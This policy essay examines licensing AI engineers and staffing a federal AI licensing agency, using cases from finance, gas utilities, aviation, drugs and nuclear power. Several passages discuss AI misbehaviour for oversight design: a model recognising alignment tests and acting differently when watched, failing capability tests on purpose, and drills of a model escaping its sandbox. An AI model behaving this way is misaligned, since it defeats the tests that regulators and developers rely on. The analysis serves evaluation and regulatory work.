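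Writing the code by hand would not let an engineer check the whole AI system, because the code is only part of it. People choose a model's basic structure, its training data and some initial settings, as Choi notes, but nobody can read the resulting weights as a structural engineer reads a drawing. If AI systems also begin to choose the data and settings, the human engineer will make even fewer of the decisions that Alabama's rule requires.

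A law could still ask an engineer to sign statements that a person can check.

| Statement | Could an engineer honestly sign it? |
|---|---|
| A human has read all the code | Rarely, if AI wrote most of it |
| The team ran every required test and reported all the results | Yes, with good records |
| The engineer has disclosed every serious problem they know of | Yes |
| Staff can shut the model down within a stated time | Yes, after a drill |
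| The model has no dangerous abilities | No; testing cannot prove this |

Such a signature certifies the team's honesty and procedures more than the model's safety, but it would still be useful. If a named engineer had been responsible for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in and could have lost their license over it, they would have had a strong reason to investigate the early signals or stop the test. The law would therefore need to require a signature before dangerous experiments as well as at release.

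### Naming the executive instead

If the signature mainly concerns procedures, the right person to hold responsible may be the executive who controls the staff, the budget and the launch date. Anthropic's June framework would have developers name accountable executives. Britain already requires this in finance, under the Senior Managers Regime it introduced for banks in 2016.

A British bank must get regulators' approval before it appoints someone to one of its most senior jobs, and must give the regulators a written statement of that person's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area the manager is responsible for, regulators can fine the manager or ban them from similar work, but only if the regulators show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

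In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of them could not get at their money. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main financial regulators, later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed its main technology supplier properly. The regulator did not have to show that Abarca had written or read any of the faulty software.

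An AI law could apply the same approach to the executives in charge of releases, security and dangerous tests. They would be responsible even if Claude wrote the code, because their duty would be to run a safe process. The regulator would supervise perhaps a few dozen people instead of many thousands, and would not have to define AI engineering or remove the industrial exemption.

But naming an executive works like licensing only if regulators can refuse the appointment, as they can in Britain, and an AI agency might hesitate to reject the founder of a famous company. A fine the size of Abarca's would also mean little to someone whose shares are worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the power to ban would matter more. And "reasonable steps" is as vague as any professional standard until someone decides how much testing and monitoring it requires.

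Executives also depend on engineers to tell them about problems, and those engineers may be afraid to speak. A law could therefore combine the two approaches, with an accountable executive for each major risk and a licensed engineer whom the company could not dismiss for refusing to sign. If the executive wanted to go ahead anyway, the company would have to send the engineer's written objection to the agency before releasing the model.

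## Does licensing people make their work safer?

Plans to license AI engineers assume that people work more safely when they need a license. Most economic studies of licensing, across many other occupations, have found higher prices without clearly better work. But in most of those occupations, a mistake only costs the customer money. The strongest study of a job in which mistakes can kill people found that licensing saved lives.

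### Higher prices, uncertain quality

According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Occupational Licenses Keep Consumers Safer?* (2015), more than 25 percent of American workers needed a state license to do their jobs in 2015, up from 5 percent in the 1950s, and one state licensed florists.

That year, the White House published a review of the research. It found that stricter licensing went with better quality in only two of 12 studies, according to the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank. Licensing also raised prices by 3 to 16 percent, according to the R Street Institute's *New White House report gives states a license to deregulate*. Furman (2016), who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told senators that licensing can protect the public but "sometimes functions as an unfair barrier to competition".

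Counting studies is a crude way to judge licensing, because a finding about florists counts as much as one about dentists. Studies of stricter licensing also often compare one licensing law with another, so they provide little evidence about what would happen without licensing.

The review drew on the work of Morris Kleiner, a labor economist at the University of Minnesota. The Mackinac Center, a free-market group in Michigan, quotes his conclusion that licensing imposes net costs on society "with little improvement to service quality, health, and safety". In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some states license and others do not. They found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced the number of people employed. On average, it reduced the total benefit that workers and consumers get from an occupation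 by 12 percent, and workers bore 70 percent of the loss.

According to the Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license*, consumers valued licensed work more, but not by enough to cover its higher price. If a license raises the price of a $100 job to $110, the figures imply that customers get about $8 of extra value for the extra $10. Workers also lost overall, because their higher pay made up for only 60 percent of what they gave up to get the license.

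This method measures quality by what customers will pay, so it leaves out harm to anyone else. If an electrician's bad wiring burns down the house next door, the neighbor's loss does not appear in the demand for electricians. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would also be third parties, so the method would miss most of the benefit of licensing AI engineers.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) used records from a website where people hire plumbers, painters and other tradespeople for their homes. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015, according to *Research*, an article in the building-trade magazine JLC. Customers cared much more about online reviews than about whether the website had verified a license. In states with stricter licensing rules, prices were higher and fewer tradespeople competed for each job, but customers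 were no happier and no more likely to use the site again.

Online reviews are a good substitute for a license when the customer can see the result. A homeowner can tell whether the paint is peeling, but may not discover a dangerous gas connection for years. The study is therefore good evidence against licensing painters, but weak evidence about work whose dangers are hidden and rare.

### Midwives

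Many American states and cities began to require licenses for midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares deaths in places that had a licensing law with deaths in places that did not yet have one. Requiring a license cut deaths among mothers by 7 to 8 percent, and may also have modestly reduced infant deaths.

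In the 1920s, about 7 American mothers died for every 1,000 births, so a reduction of this size would have saved roughly one mother in every 2,000 births. Because the study measured deaths instead of customers' opinions, it is more relevant to safety than the research on home repairs.

By 1900, doctors knew that clean hands and instruments prevent many of the infections that killed new mothers. A licensing board could teach midwives this rule, test them on it and exclude those who ignored it. Experts have not yet worked out what AI engineers should do to make their work safe, and the study does not show that licensing would help an occupation in that position.

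### Doctors, pilots and reactor operators

Every American state licenses doctors, and federal law requires licenses for airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators, so researchers have no unlicensed group for comparison. Kleiner and Soltas say their results reveal little about medicine and law. This kind of evidence cannot show how many patients or passengers the licenses save.

There are still good reasons to expect larger benefits from licensing pilots and reactor operators than from licensing hairdressers. Their mistakes can kill people, and passengers cannot judge a pilot's skill before they board. Regulators also test pilots and reactor operators repeatedly on the work itself, while many other licenses depend on a single exam near the start of a career. Airline pilots must keep showing in a simulator that they can handle emergencies such as an engine failure. The Nuclear Regulatory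 Commission licenses each reactor operator for a particular plant, and the operator must pass an operating test every year and a written exam every two years.

Even in aviation, a tougher entry rule can fail to address the cause of a crash. In February 2009, a Colgan Air captain reacted wrongly to a warning that his plane was about to stall, and the crash near Buffalo, New York, killed 50 people. Congress responded by raising the minimum for most new airline pilots from 250 flight hours to 1,500. Both pilots already had more than 1,500 hours, so the new rule would not have stopped them from flying. A later requirement to practice stall recovery in simulators did address the captain's mistake.

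### The exam that 81 people took

Software engineering is the closest precedent for licensing AI engineers. Texas had restricted the title "engineer" to license holders since 1937, and in June 1998 its engineering board voted to add software engineering to the disciplines it licensed, according to Communications of the ACM's *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*. Texas was the first state to do so.

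The Texas board asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society for help with an exam. The two professional societies had worked together since 1993 to develop software engineering as a profession. In May 1999 the ACM's council voted to oppose licensing as "premature". In June 2000 the ACM left the societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too concerned with licensing.

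In *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2002), John White and Barbara Simons explained why the ACM opposed licensing. The ACM thought the public would take a license as an official assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, and that the field knew too little to give that assurance.

An ACM task force also found many practical problems, which its chairs described in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Communications of the ACM). Every candidate would have to pass a general engineering exam that covered thermodynamics and fluid mechanics. Examiners typically took three years to update an exam, which was too slow for computing. They used only multiple-choice questions because candidates who lost marks on written answers had brought legal challenges. The task force thought such questions could not test the judgment that safety-critical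 software requires. Because of the industrial exemption, almost nobody who wrote safety-critical software would need the license.

Supporters went ahead without the ACM. Ten state licensing boards wrote in favor of a national exam, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the licensing exams for American engineers, first offered the software exam in 2013. Only 81 people took it in the first five annual sittings, and 19 registered for the one in April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it dropped this one after April 2019.

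The general engineering exam discouraged some people from seeking the license. IEEE-USA InSight notes that many competent software engineers had not studied the subjects it covered, and those who had could take an existing computer engineering exam instead. But the main reason was probably that most software engineers didn't need the license. They could get the same job without it, and their employers had no legal reason to ask for it. According to the Communications of the ACM article, about 40 percent of civil engineers held a license in 2001, compared with only 10 percent of electrical engineers. Civil engineers often need one because state agencies require a licensed engineer to approve plans for roads and buildings.

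The exam produced too few licensed programmers for anyone to study whether they write safer software. Judging by its failure, a voluntary license for AI engineers would probably attract hardly anyone. A new federal board could avoid some of the ACM's objections by writing its own exam and leaving out fluid mechanics. The three-year updating cycle would be harder to avoid, and an exam on controlling AI models could be out of date before the first candidates took it.

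### A missing seal in the Merrimack Valley

Supporters of engineering licenses often cite the 2018 gas explosions in Massachusetts. On September 13, a crew working for Columbia Gas was replacing an old cast-iron gas main with a plastic one. Devices called regulators reduced the gas from about 75 pounds per square inch to about 0.5 before it entered homes. Small pipes called sensing lines still connected these regulators to the old main, so when the crew cut off that main and its pressure fell, the regulators opened fully and let gas through at too high a pressure. The explosions and fires killed one person and put at least 21 in the hospital.

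The engineer who planned the work had a degree but not yet enough experience to take the licensing exam. He had not looked at the drawings that showed the sensing lines, and knew little about what would happen if they stopped working. The department that maintained the pressure regulators did not review the plan. In November 2018 the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, said that a review by every department, along with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the mistake. The agency considered the two measures together, so its statement does not show that the seal alone would have been enough.

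The NTSB's final report, from September 2019, gives reasons to doubt that licensing makes work safer. Two licensed engineers at the parent company had to review the project and sign off on it. Neither was in responsible charge of the work, and the law did not require either to seal the plans. A construction leader signed all three reviews without objecting that the plan left out moving the sensing lines, although between the first and second reviews he had emailed the regulator department about the need to move them. The report's statement of probable cause cites "weak engineering management" and does not mention the missing seal.

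A seal might still have helped by making one engineer responsible for the whole project. But an extra reviewer adds little if everyone relies on the same incomplete drawing.

Other precautions did not depend on anyone noticing the mistake in the plan. Until about 2014, Columbia Gas had a technician watch the pressure during this kind of work, ready to act if something went wrong. The company did not explain why it stopped. The NTSB had investigated a nearly identical accident in El Paso, Texas, in 1977. After this accident, it recommended that federal rules require low-pressure gas systems to have protection that no single error can defeat.

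On December 31, less than seven weeks after the recommendation, the governor of Massachusetts signed a law requiring a licensed engineer's stamp on plans for gas work that could seriously endanger the public. The NTSB (2019) then urged 31 other states to end their exemptions, though a corrected copy of its report lists 34.

APGA (2019), which represents publicly owned gas utilities, agreed that people with the right knowledge should approve such plans but denied that a license was the only way to prove that knowledge. The state's later rules partly support that view. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Order Adopting Final Regulations* (2021) also requires the engineer to understand gas systems in general and the company's own pipelines and procedures. For complex projects, the engineer must supervise the planning and help make sure the steps are in the right order. These duties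 address what went wrong in 2018 more directly than the license does.

### When practitioners run the board

A license can deter carelessness only if careless people sometimes lose it. In 2011 the consumer group Public Citizen reported on 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or withdrawn their right to work there between 1990 and 2009. State medical boards had taken no action against 55 percent of them. The hospitals had seen these doctors' work and thought it bad enough to limit. However, a hospital's decision does not prove that a doctor is dangerous, and Public Citizen campaigns for tougher discipline.

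Medical boards rely heavily on complaints, and their investigations can be slow even when the complaint comes from another doctor. A surgeon complained to the Texas Medical Board in 2012 about Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon who had maimed patients. Duntsch kept operating until the board suspended his license in June 2013, and he was later sentenced to life in prison.

Boards can also be too eager to act when the target is a competitor. In North Carolina, practicing dentists held six of the eight seats on the state dental board, and other dentists elected them. When shops and salons began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and many of the letters warned that practicing dentistry without a license was a crime. The shops and salons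 stopped offering the service.

The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to join together to shut out rivals. The board argued that it was exempt because it was part of the state government. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the board, six to three, holding that a board controlled by people who work in the occupation it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises its decisions. A state can do this by having an official from outside the occupation review the decisions, with the power to veto or change them.

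The ruling would apply to a state board for AI engineers if working AI engineers controlled it. But Sharma wants a federal board, and antitrust law generally does not apply to federal agencies. Congress would have to write a safeguard against control by engineers into the statute, for example by giving people from outside the profession a majority of the seats. Sharma's even split of seats would let the engineers block any decision by voting together.

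### A few thousand specialists

The findings on prices matter least for frontier AI. Suppose 3,000 specialists earn an average of $1 million a year and licensing raises their pay by 10 percent. That would cost the industry $300 million a year, which is little compared with what the largest developers spend on chips. The fall in employment matters more. If 300 of the 3,000 could not qualify, perhaps because they were self-taught or had trained abroad, companies could not easily replace them, and some of the 300 might be working on safety. A board could limit this damage by testing what people can do, regardless of where they studied.

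Discipline that depends on complaints would probably work less well for AI engineers than for doctors. Patients, nurses and other hospitals often see a doctor's mistakes, but almost everyone who sees an AI engineer skip a test works for the same company and may own shares in it. However, a regulator with so few people to supervise could examine every license holder regularly instead of waiting for complaints, which no medical board could afford to do.

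The reactor operator's license is therefore a better template than the doctor's. A law could require a license only for the few hundred people who run dangerous tests or control the systems that shut AI models down. Examiners would test them at work with staged emergencies, such as a model that has just escaped its sandbox and reached the internet. These exams would test definite skills, the kind that made licensing useful for midwives. However, nobody has measured how much safety the reactor operator's license adds.

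A drill would also test the company. At Columbia Gas, the people who knew about the sensing lines did not make sure the plan included the lines. If a license holder spotted the escaped model but had to wait for a vice president's permission to shut it down, the examiner would see the delay and could require the company to change its rules.

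## What would the licensing agency need?

Examiners who stage an AI escape must understand the model, the sandbox and the company's chain of command. Few people outside the AI companies do, so a licensing agency would have to recruit from those companies or train its own staff. It would also need money, enough time for each review, a legal right to see unreleased models, and agreed ways to measure how dangerous a model is. The United States has a small group of good testers but little else that the agency would need.

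### Small testing centers, large regulators

The testers work at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, which the administration had renamed by October 2026. Its new official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists tasks such as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and chemical weapons, but not approving or refusing anything.

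Congress gave the federal AI security center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the total at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year federal loan. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million (about $89 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

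Published comparisons of the two differ. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, says the American center gets about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The funding figures differ mainly because the first comparison leaves out the loan.

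The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on frontier models. The table's figures for the three older US regulators are round numbers for 2024, before later job cuts.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Can it stop a product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Less than a third of the UK institute's | $10 million to $15 million | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | £66 million | No |
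| EU AI Office | More than 125 | Part of the European Commission's budget | The Commission can, after release |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | More than 18,000 | About $7 billion | Yes, before sale |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), safety staff only | About 7,500 | About $1.8 billion | Yes, before sale |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | About 2,800 | About $950 million | Yes, before construction and again before operation |

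The totals exaggerate the difference, because the older agencies do much more than approve new products. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA oversees goods that make up a fifth of American consumer spending. The FAA's safety staff also inspect airlines and license pilots. An AI agency supervising a few companies could be far smaller.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to do a limited version of its present job and $84 million to do all of it. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does, it would spend $850 million. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, but prepared that request before Anthropic announced Mythos. A bill that a House committee approved in June would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to authorize $100 million, then withdrew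 it. He said nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed.

Even IFP's larger figure covers only testing, standards, monitoring and advice. A licensing agency would also need inspectors to visit data centers, investigators to look into accidents, and lawyers to defend its license refusals in court.

### Hiring people the companies also want

In its estimate, IFP assumes that each technical employee would earn $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and cost about $350,000 including overheads. IFP would use special hiring rules to pay senior researchers more. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

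OpenAI's blueprint suggests rules for faster hiring, like those the government used for its semiconductor program. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that such rules speed up hiring but don't close the pay gap. It also considers it almost unavoidable that people will move between the companies and the agency, because hardly anyone else has the expertise.

CAISI has attracted good people despite this. Transformer reports that many consider the center's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. But the center has had more trouble keeping a director. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to the commerce secretary that the center's new head, Collin Burns, had lost the job after four days in April, and that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned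 after three months. The head of NIST, the standards institute that houses the center, then took over as acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

More money alone would not solve this problem. The White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI could "benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), and the turnover came afterwards. A developer that applied for a license in April might have dealt with three different heads before the end of July.

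### Thirty reviews a year

An invented caseload gives a rough idea of the staff a licensing agency would need. Suppose five developers each release six covered models a year, and each review takes 30 days:

5 × 6 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5 reviews running at once

If each review needs a team of ten, the agency needs 25 reviewers. At IFP's rate they would cost about $8.8 million a year, which is less than CAISI already gets.

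But 25 reviewers are enough only if the applications arrive evenly. If they arrived at random, three or more reviews would be running about 45 percent of the time, and five or more about 10 percent. Companies also watch each other's launches, so applications could cluster. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, so two 30-day reviews would have overlapped. To handle five reviews at once, the agency would need 50 reviewers, at a cost of $17.5 million. During quiet periods, half of them could build new tests or inspect companies.

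The caseload would also grow if the law covered more than release. A quarterly check on each developer's best unreleased model would add 20 reviews a year and raise the average number running at once from 2.5 to about 4.1. Training applications, significant updates and resubmitted models that had failed would add more. Still, the total is small for a federal regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, and argues that at this scale government staff might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

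### What happens when a review runs late

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency can keep up, and constrains them least when the agency is busiest. In the invented caseload, an agency with 20 reviewers could complete at most 24 full reviews a year, so at least six of the 30 models would be released without one. With ten reviewers, at least 18 would. A developer whose model might not pass would also have a reason to apply during the busiest month, when the agency is most likely to miss the deadline.

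The institute suggests matching the budget to the number of evaluations, or replacing automatic release with a limited extension. Without more staff, extensions could delay a company repeatedly.

Pressure to meet review deadlines may make an agency less careful. In 1992, Congress and the drug industry agreed on deadlines for the FDA's drug reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems, including withdrawals from the market, than other drugs. FDA officials disputed the data, but a 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern. Difficult drugs may both take longer to review and turn out to be more dangerous, which could explain part of the result. If the deadlines were also a cause, an agency that never missed one could still be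 approving products too hastily.

### Drugs: the work companies do before they apply

In 1937 the drug company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The company's laboratory had checked the medicine's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but according to *Certified Safe*, nobody had tested whether it was toxic. In 1938 Congress required evidence that drugs are safe, and in 1962 it also required evidence that they work.

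Before the 1962 law, companies sold many drugs without finding out whether they worked. Officials later reviewed drugs that had come onto the market since 1938, and by 1984 they had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Today a company normally tests a new drug on a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, then on perhaps a few hundred patients, and then in larger trials. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, and companies abandon most of the others before asking for approval.

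Carpenter's work on the FDA emphasizes that because the agency can refuse a drug, companies run experiments they might otherwise skip and design them to answer the agency's questions. An AI agency could have a similar influence without refusing many models. If it announced that every application must include a test of whether the model helps novices make a pathogen, developers would start running that test during training. The agency would need staff to meet developers early and agree on how to run the test, as FDA reviewers do with drug companies.

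Requiring this knowledge before approval can keep useful products off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Later researchers disagreed about how much of the fall the law had caused. An AI agency could limit such losses by requiring only tests whose results might change its decision.

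### Aircraft: when the applicant checks itself

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorizes manufacturers' employees to approve some of the work on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees belonged to the unit that handled these approvals, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to the unit, but by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

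The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing increased the amount MCAS could move the tail's horizontal stabilizer at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. MCAS relied on a single sensor. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

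The employees who acted for the FAA still worked for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced or perceived undue pressure. A House committee investigating the crashes cited the survey in 2020 and criticized the FAA's supervision. Later that year, Congress gave the FAA more control over who may act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

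*Certified Safe* (2024) presents aircraft approval as a success, noting that US commercial aviation had had only two deaths since 2010. That count leaves out the two MAX crashes because they happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia, but the FAA had approved the aircraft. Flying became steadily safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated work, so delegation is not always dangerous, but the crashes are evidence that an agency needs enough experts of its own to notice when a delegated part of a product has become more dangerous. An AI agency that relied on private assessors, or on a developer's own tests, would need staff who could repeat some of the work and were told about every important change.

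### Reactors: fees and years of waiting

Since the early 1990s, Congress has made the NRC recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Applicants have paid for staff time by the hour, at about $300 in recent years. A company with an unfamiliar design therefore pays for the time staff spend learning about it, which favors designs they already know. In 2024 Congress ordered a lower hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors.

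Applicants spend far more on producing the evidence than on fees. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office reported that developing a new reactor design and getting it certified could cost $1 billion to $2 billion, including $50 million to $75 million in Nuclear Regulatory Commission fees.

Applicants also wait a long time. The NRC took about three and a half years to complete its technical review of a small reactor designed by NuScale, finishing in August 2020, and did not certify the design until January 2023. By then NuScale wanted to build a more powerful version and had applied for approval of that one, which it received in May 2025. Slow licensing is one reason Americans build few reactors, along with expensive construction and cheap natural gas. But an AI model is likely to be out of date within a year, so a review that took nearly as long as the NRC's would amount to a ban.

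Hourly fees would be a poor choice for AI because a small company with a new kind of model would pay the most relative to its size. A charge based on each developer's spending would avoid this. If an agency with IFP's $84 million budget handled 30 releases a year, each would cost an average of $2.8 million. The FDA charged about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026 for an application that included clinical data.

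### Where the comparison with drugs fails

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell warn that the FDA's drug approval system would fit frontier AI badly if it were simply copied.

The agency may struggle to decide what it has approved, because an AI model can change after its review, whereas every tablet of a drug contains the same substance as the tablets in the trial. Several companies may also share responsibility for the model, such as the developer, the firm that adapts it and the firm that sells it.

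Drugs also have stated uses, so the FDA can compare a medicine's benefits and harms in patients with a particular illness. A general-purpose model has no typical user for whom an agency could make the same comparison.

The third problem is that AI testers have no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, whereas cancer researchers can count how many patients are alive after five years. Carpenter and Ezell, like Lyons, stress that nobody can even list all the possible harms.

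Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. They think governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests, which might remove some of the obstacles. This supports building the agency's testing staff before giving it the power to refuse licenses. But a model might cause serious harm before the tests are good enough.

### Getting access to the models

CAISI can test an American company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. Transformer reports that no developer or federal official is legally required to act on CAISI's findings. Access within the government was also uneven in 2026. According to IFP, the agency responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure from hackers still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after the company had given it to selected organizations.

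The British institute has no power to regulate either, but it has done better than CAISI. It gets leading models before release and says its access helps companies make safety decisions. According to Transformer, the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This fits the difference in their budgets, but CAISI may have found weaknesses that were kept secret.

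A licensing law would solve the legal problem by making access a condition of the license, but the agency would still need a secure place to work. Tests for biological or nuclear weapons risks may use classified information, so the staff would need security clearances and the computers would need special protection. The Institute for Security and Technology says the arrangements for clearances and for sharing data between agencies do not yet exist in usable form.

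Experts disagree about how much computing power the agency would have to buy. The institute considers it a smaller obstacle than staff, because running a finished model costs much less than training one. The UK's AI Security Institute is more worried, and warned in July that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). A model that fails a task after an hour of attempts may succeed after a week.

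IFP's formula leaves about $5.7 million of the $84 million total for computing, or $190,000 for each of the 30 releases in the hypothetical caseload. A criminal group or a foreign state could spend more than that on a single attack. The agency could require developers to supply the computing for their own reviews, provided its staff decided how long each test ran.

### Tests without an agreed scale

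The agency would also have to decide what counts as too dangerous. For biological and chemical weapons, testers try to measure uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. NIST has published draft guidance on measuring uplift and is taking comments until February 22, 2027, so even the government's voluntary advice is not yet final. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks and the first from its partnership with the renamed center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

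Other dangers are harder to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology finds no accepted method for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. It also warns that agreeing on definitions can take years. Congress passed a 2022 law requiring reports of serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and four years later officials had not settled which attacks it covers.

Until better measures exist, the agency would mostly have to apply the broad principles that Schuett and colleagues recommend for the early years. This means judging whether a developer's precautions are adequate, which takes longer than checking that the developer ran a named test. The agency would therefore need the most expert time per model in its early years, when it would have the fewest experts.

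### When the model suspects a test

Even a good test can mislead if the model behaves differently when someone is watching. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test for misalignment, in 96 percent of cases. An agency could not safely assume that the model would act the same way in ordinary use, although the finding does not show that it hid anything.

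Suppose a model takes a dangerous action in 1 percent of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspected a test, 1,000 tests would reveal about ten dangerous actions. If it suspected a test 96 percent of the time, only 40 of the 1,000 runs could reveal a dangerous action, and the agency would have a 67 percent chance of seeing none. The agency would need 25,000 tests to get 1,000 runs in which the model did not suspect a test.

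Testers can make their tests harder for a model to recognize by copying real customers' work, and the agency can require developers to keep monitoring the model after release. Tests of ability are less affected when a model recognizes them, because it cannot fake a successful break-in, though it can fail on purpose.

### Could AI do the reviewing?

An understaffed agency would be tempted to use AI models as reviewers. The models could run thousands of tests and search the records for suspicious behavior, which would save a lot of time. IFP notes that human evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it really solved a problem or the test was faulty.

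Judging whether a safety plan is good is a different skill. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave AI models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

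The human score also shows why the agency would need teams. If three people each had a 77 percent chance of matching the label and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would match it about 87 percent of the time. Three models that each had a 60 percent chance would reach only 65 percent, and probably less, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. The study compared research proposals, so AI might do better or worse at judging a developer's safety case. For now, AI could help each team of ten examine more evidence in its 30 days, but the agency should not count on it to replace many of the team's members.

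## How could the licensing agency be held to account?

Skilled staff would help a licensing agency judge models correctly, but they would not stop its leaders from abusing their power. The agency could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market, and every developer would have to come back to it with each new model. Lawmakers can restrain the agency with clear standards, hearings and court review, though some of these would also slow its response to a dangerous model.

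### How officials could misuse a license

Favoritism would be easy to hide because every review involves judgment. Officials could approve one company's model in 30 days and keep asking its rival for more evidence. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could restrict one developer's model while allowing a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

Officials could also punish a critic. In a case that did not involve a license, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, during a dispute over the possible use of the company's models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the label did not address a credible threat and was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the administration's position in contract talks, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects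 Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The judge called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a parallel label based on a different rule. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It attributed the label to the company's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review. Judges had disagreed about why officials acted in the same dispute, and a developer that lost its license after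 criticizing the government could expect the same difficulty proving a motive.

Licensing would also let officials influence models' answers. The Center for American Progress points to the president's order against "woke AI" and finds it easy to imagine an administration secretly demanding changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. A developer losing $10 million a day to delay might agree and tell nobody. Secrecy also makes the other abuses harder to detect, which is one reason critics worried about the unpublished framework of August 2026.

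An honest agency could still be too cautious. Suppose a model is worth $10 million a day to the public and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so one day's delay costs the public 100 times as much. But the official who approves the model may lose their career if the harm happens and will get little credit for the benefits, so they have good reason to ask for one more test.

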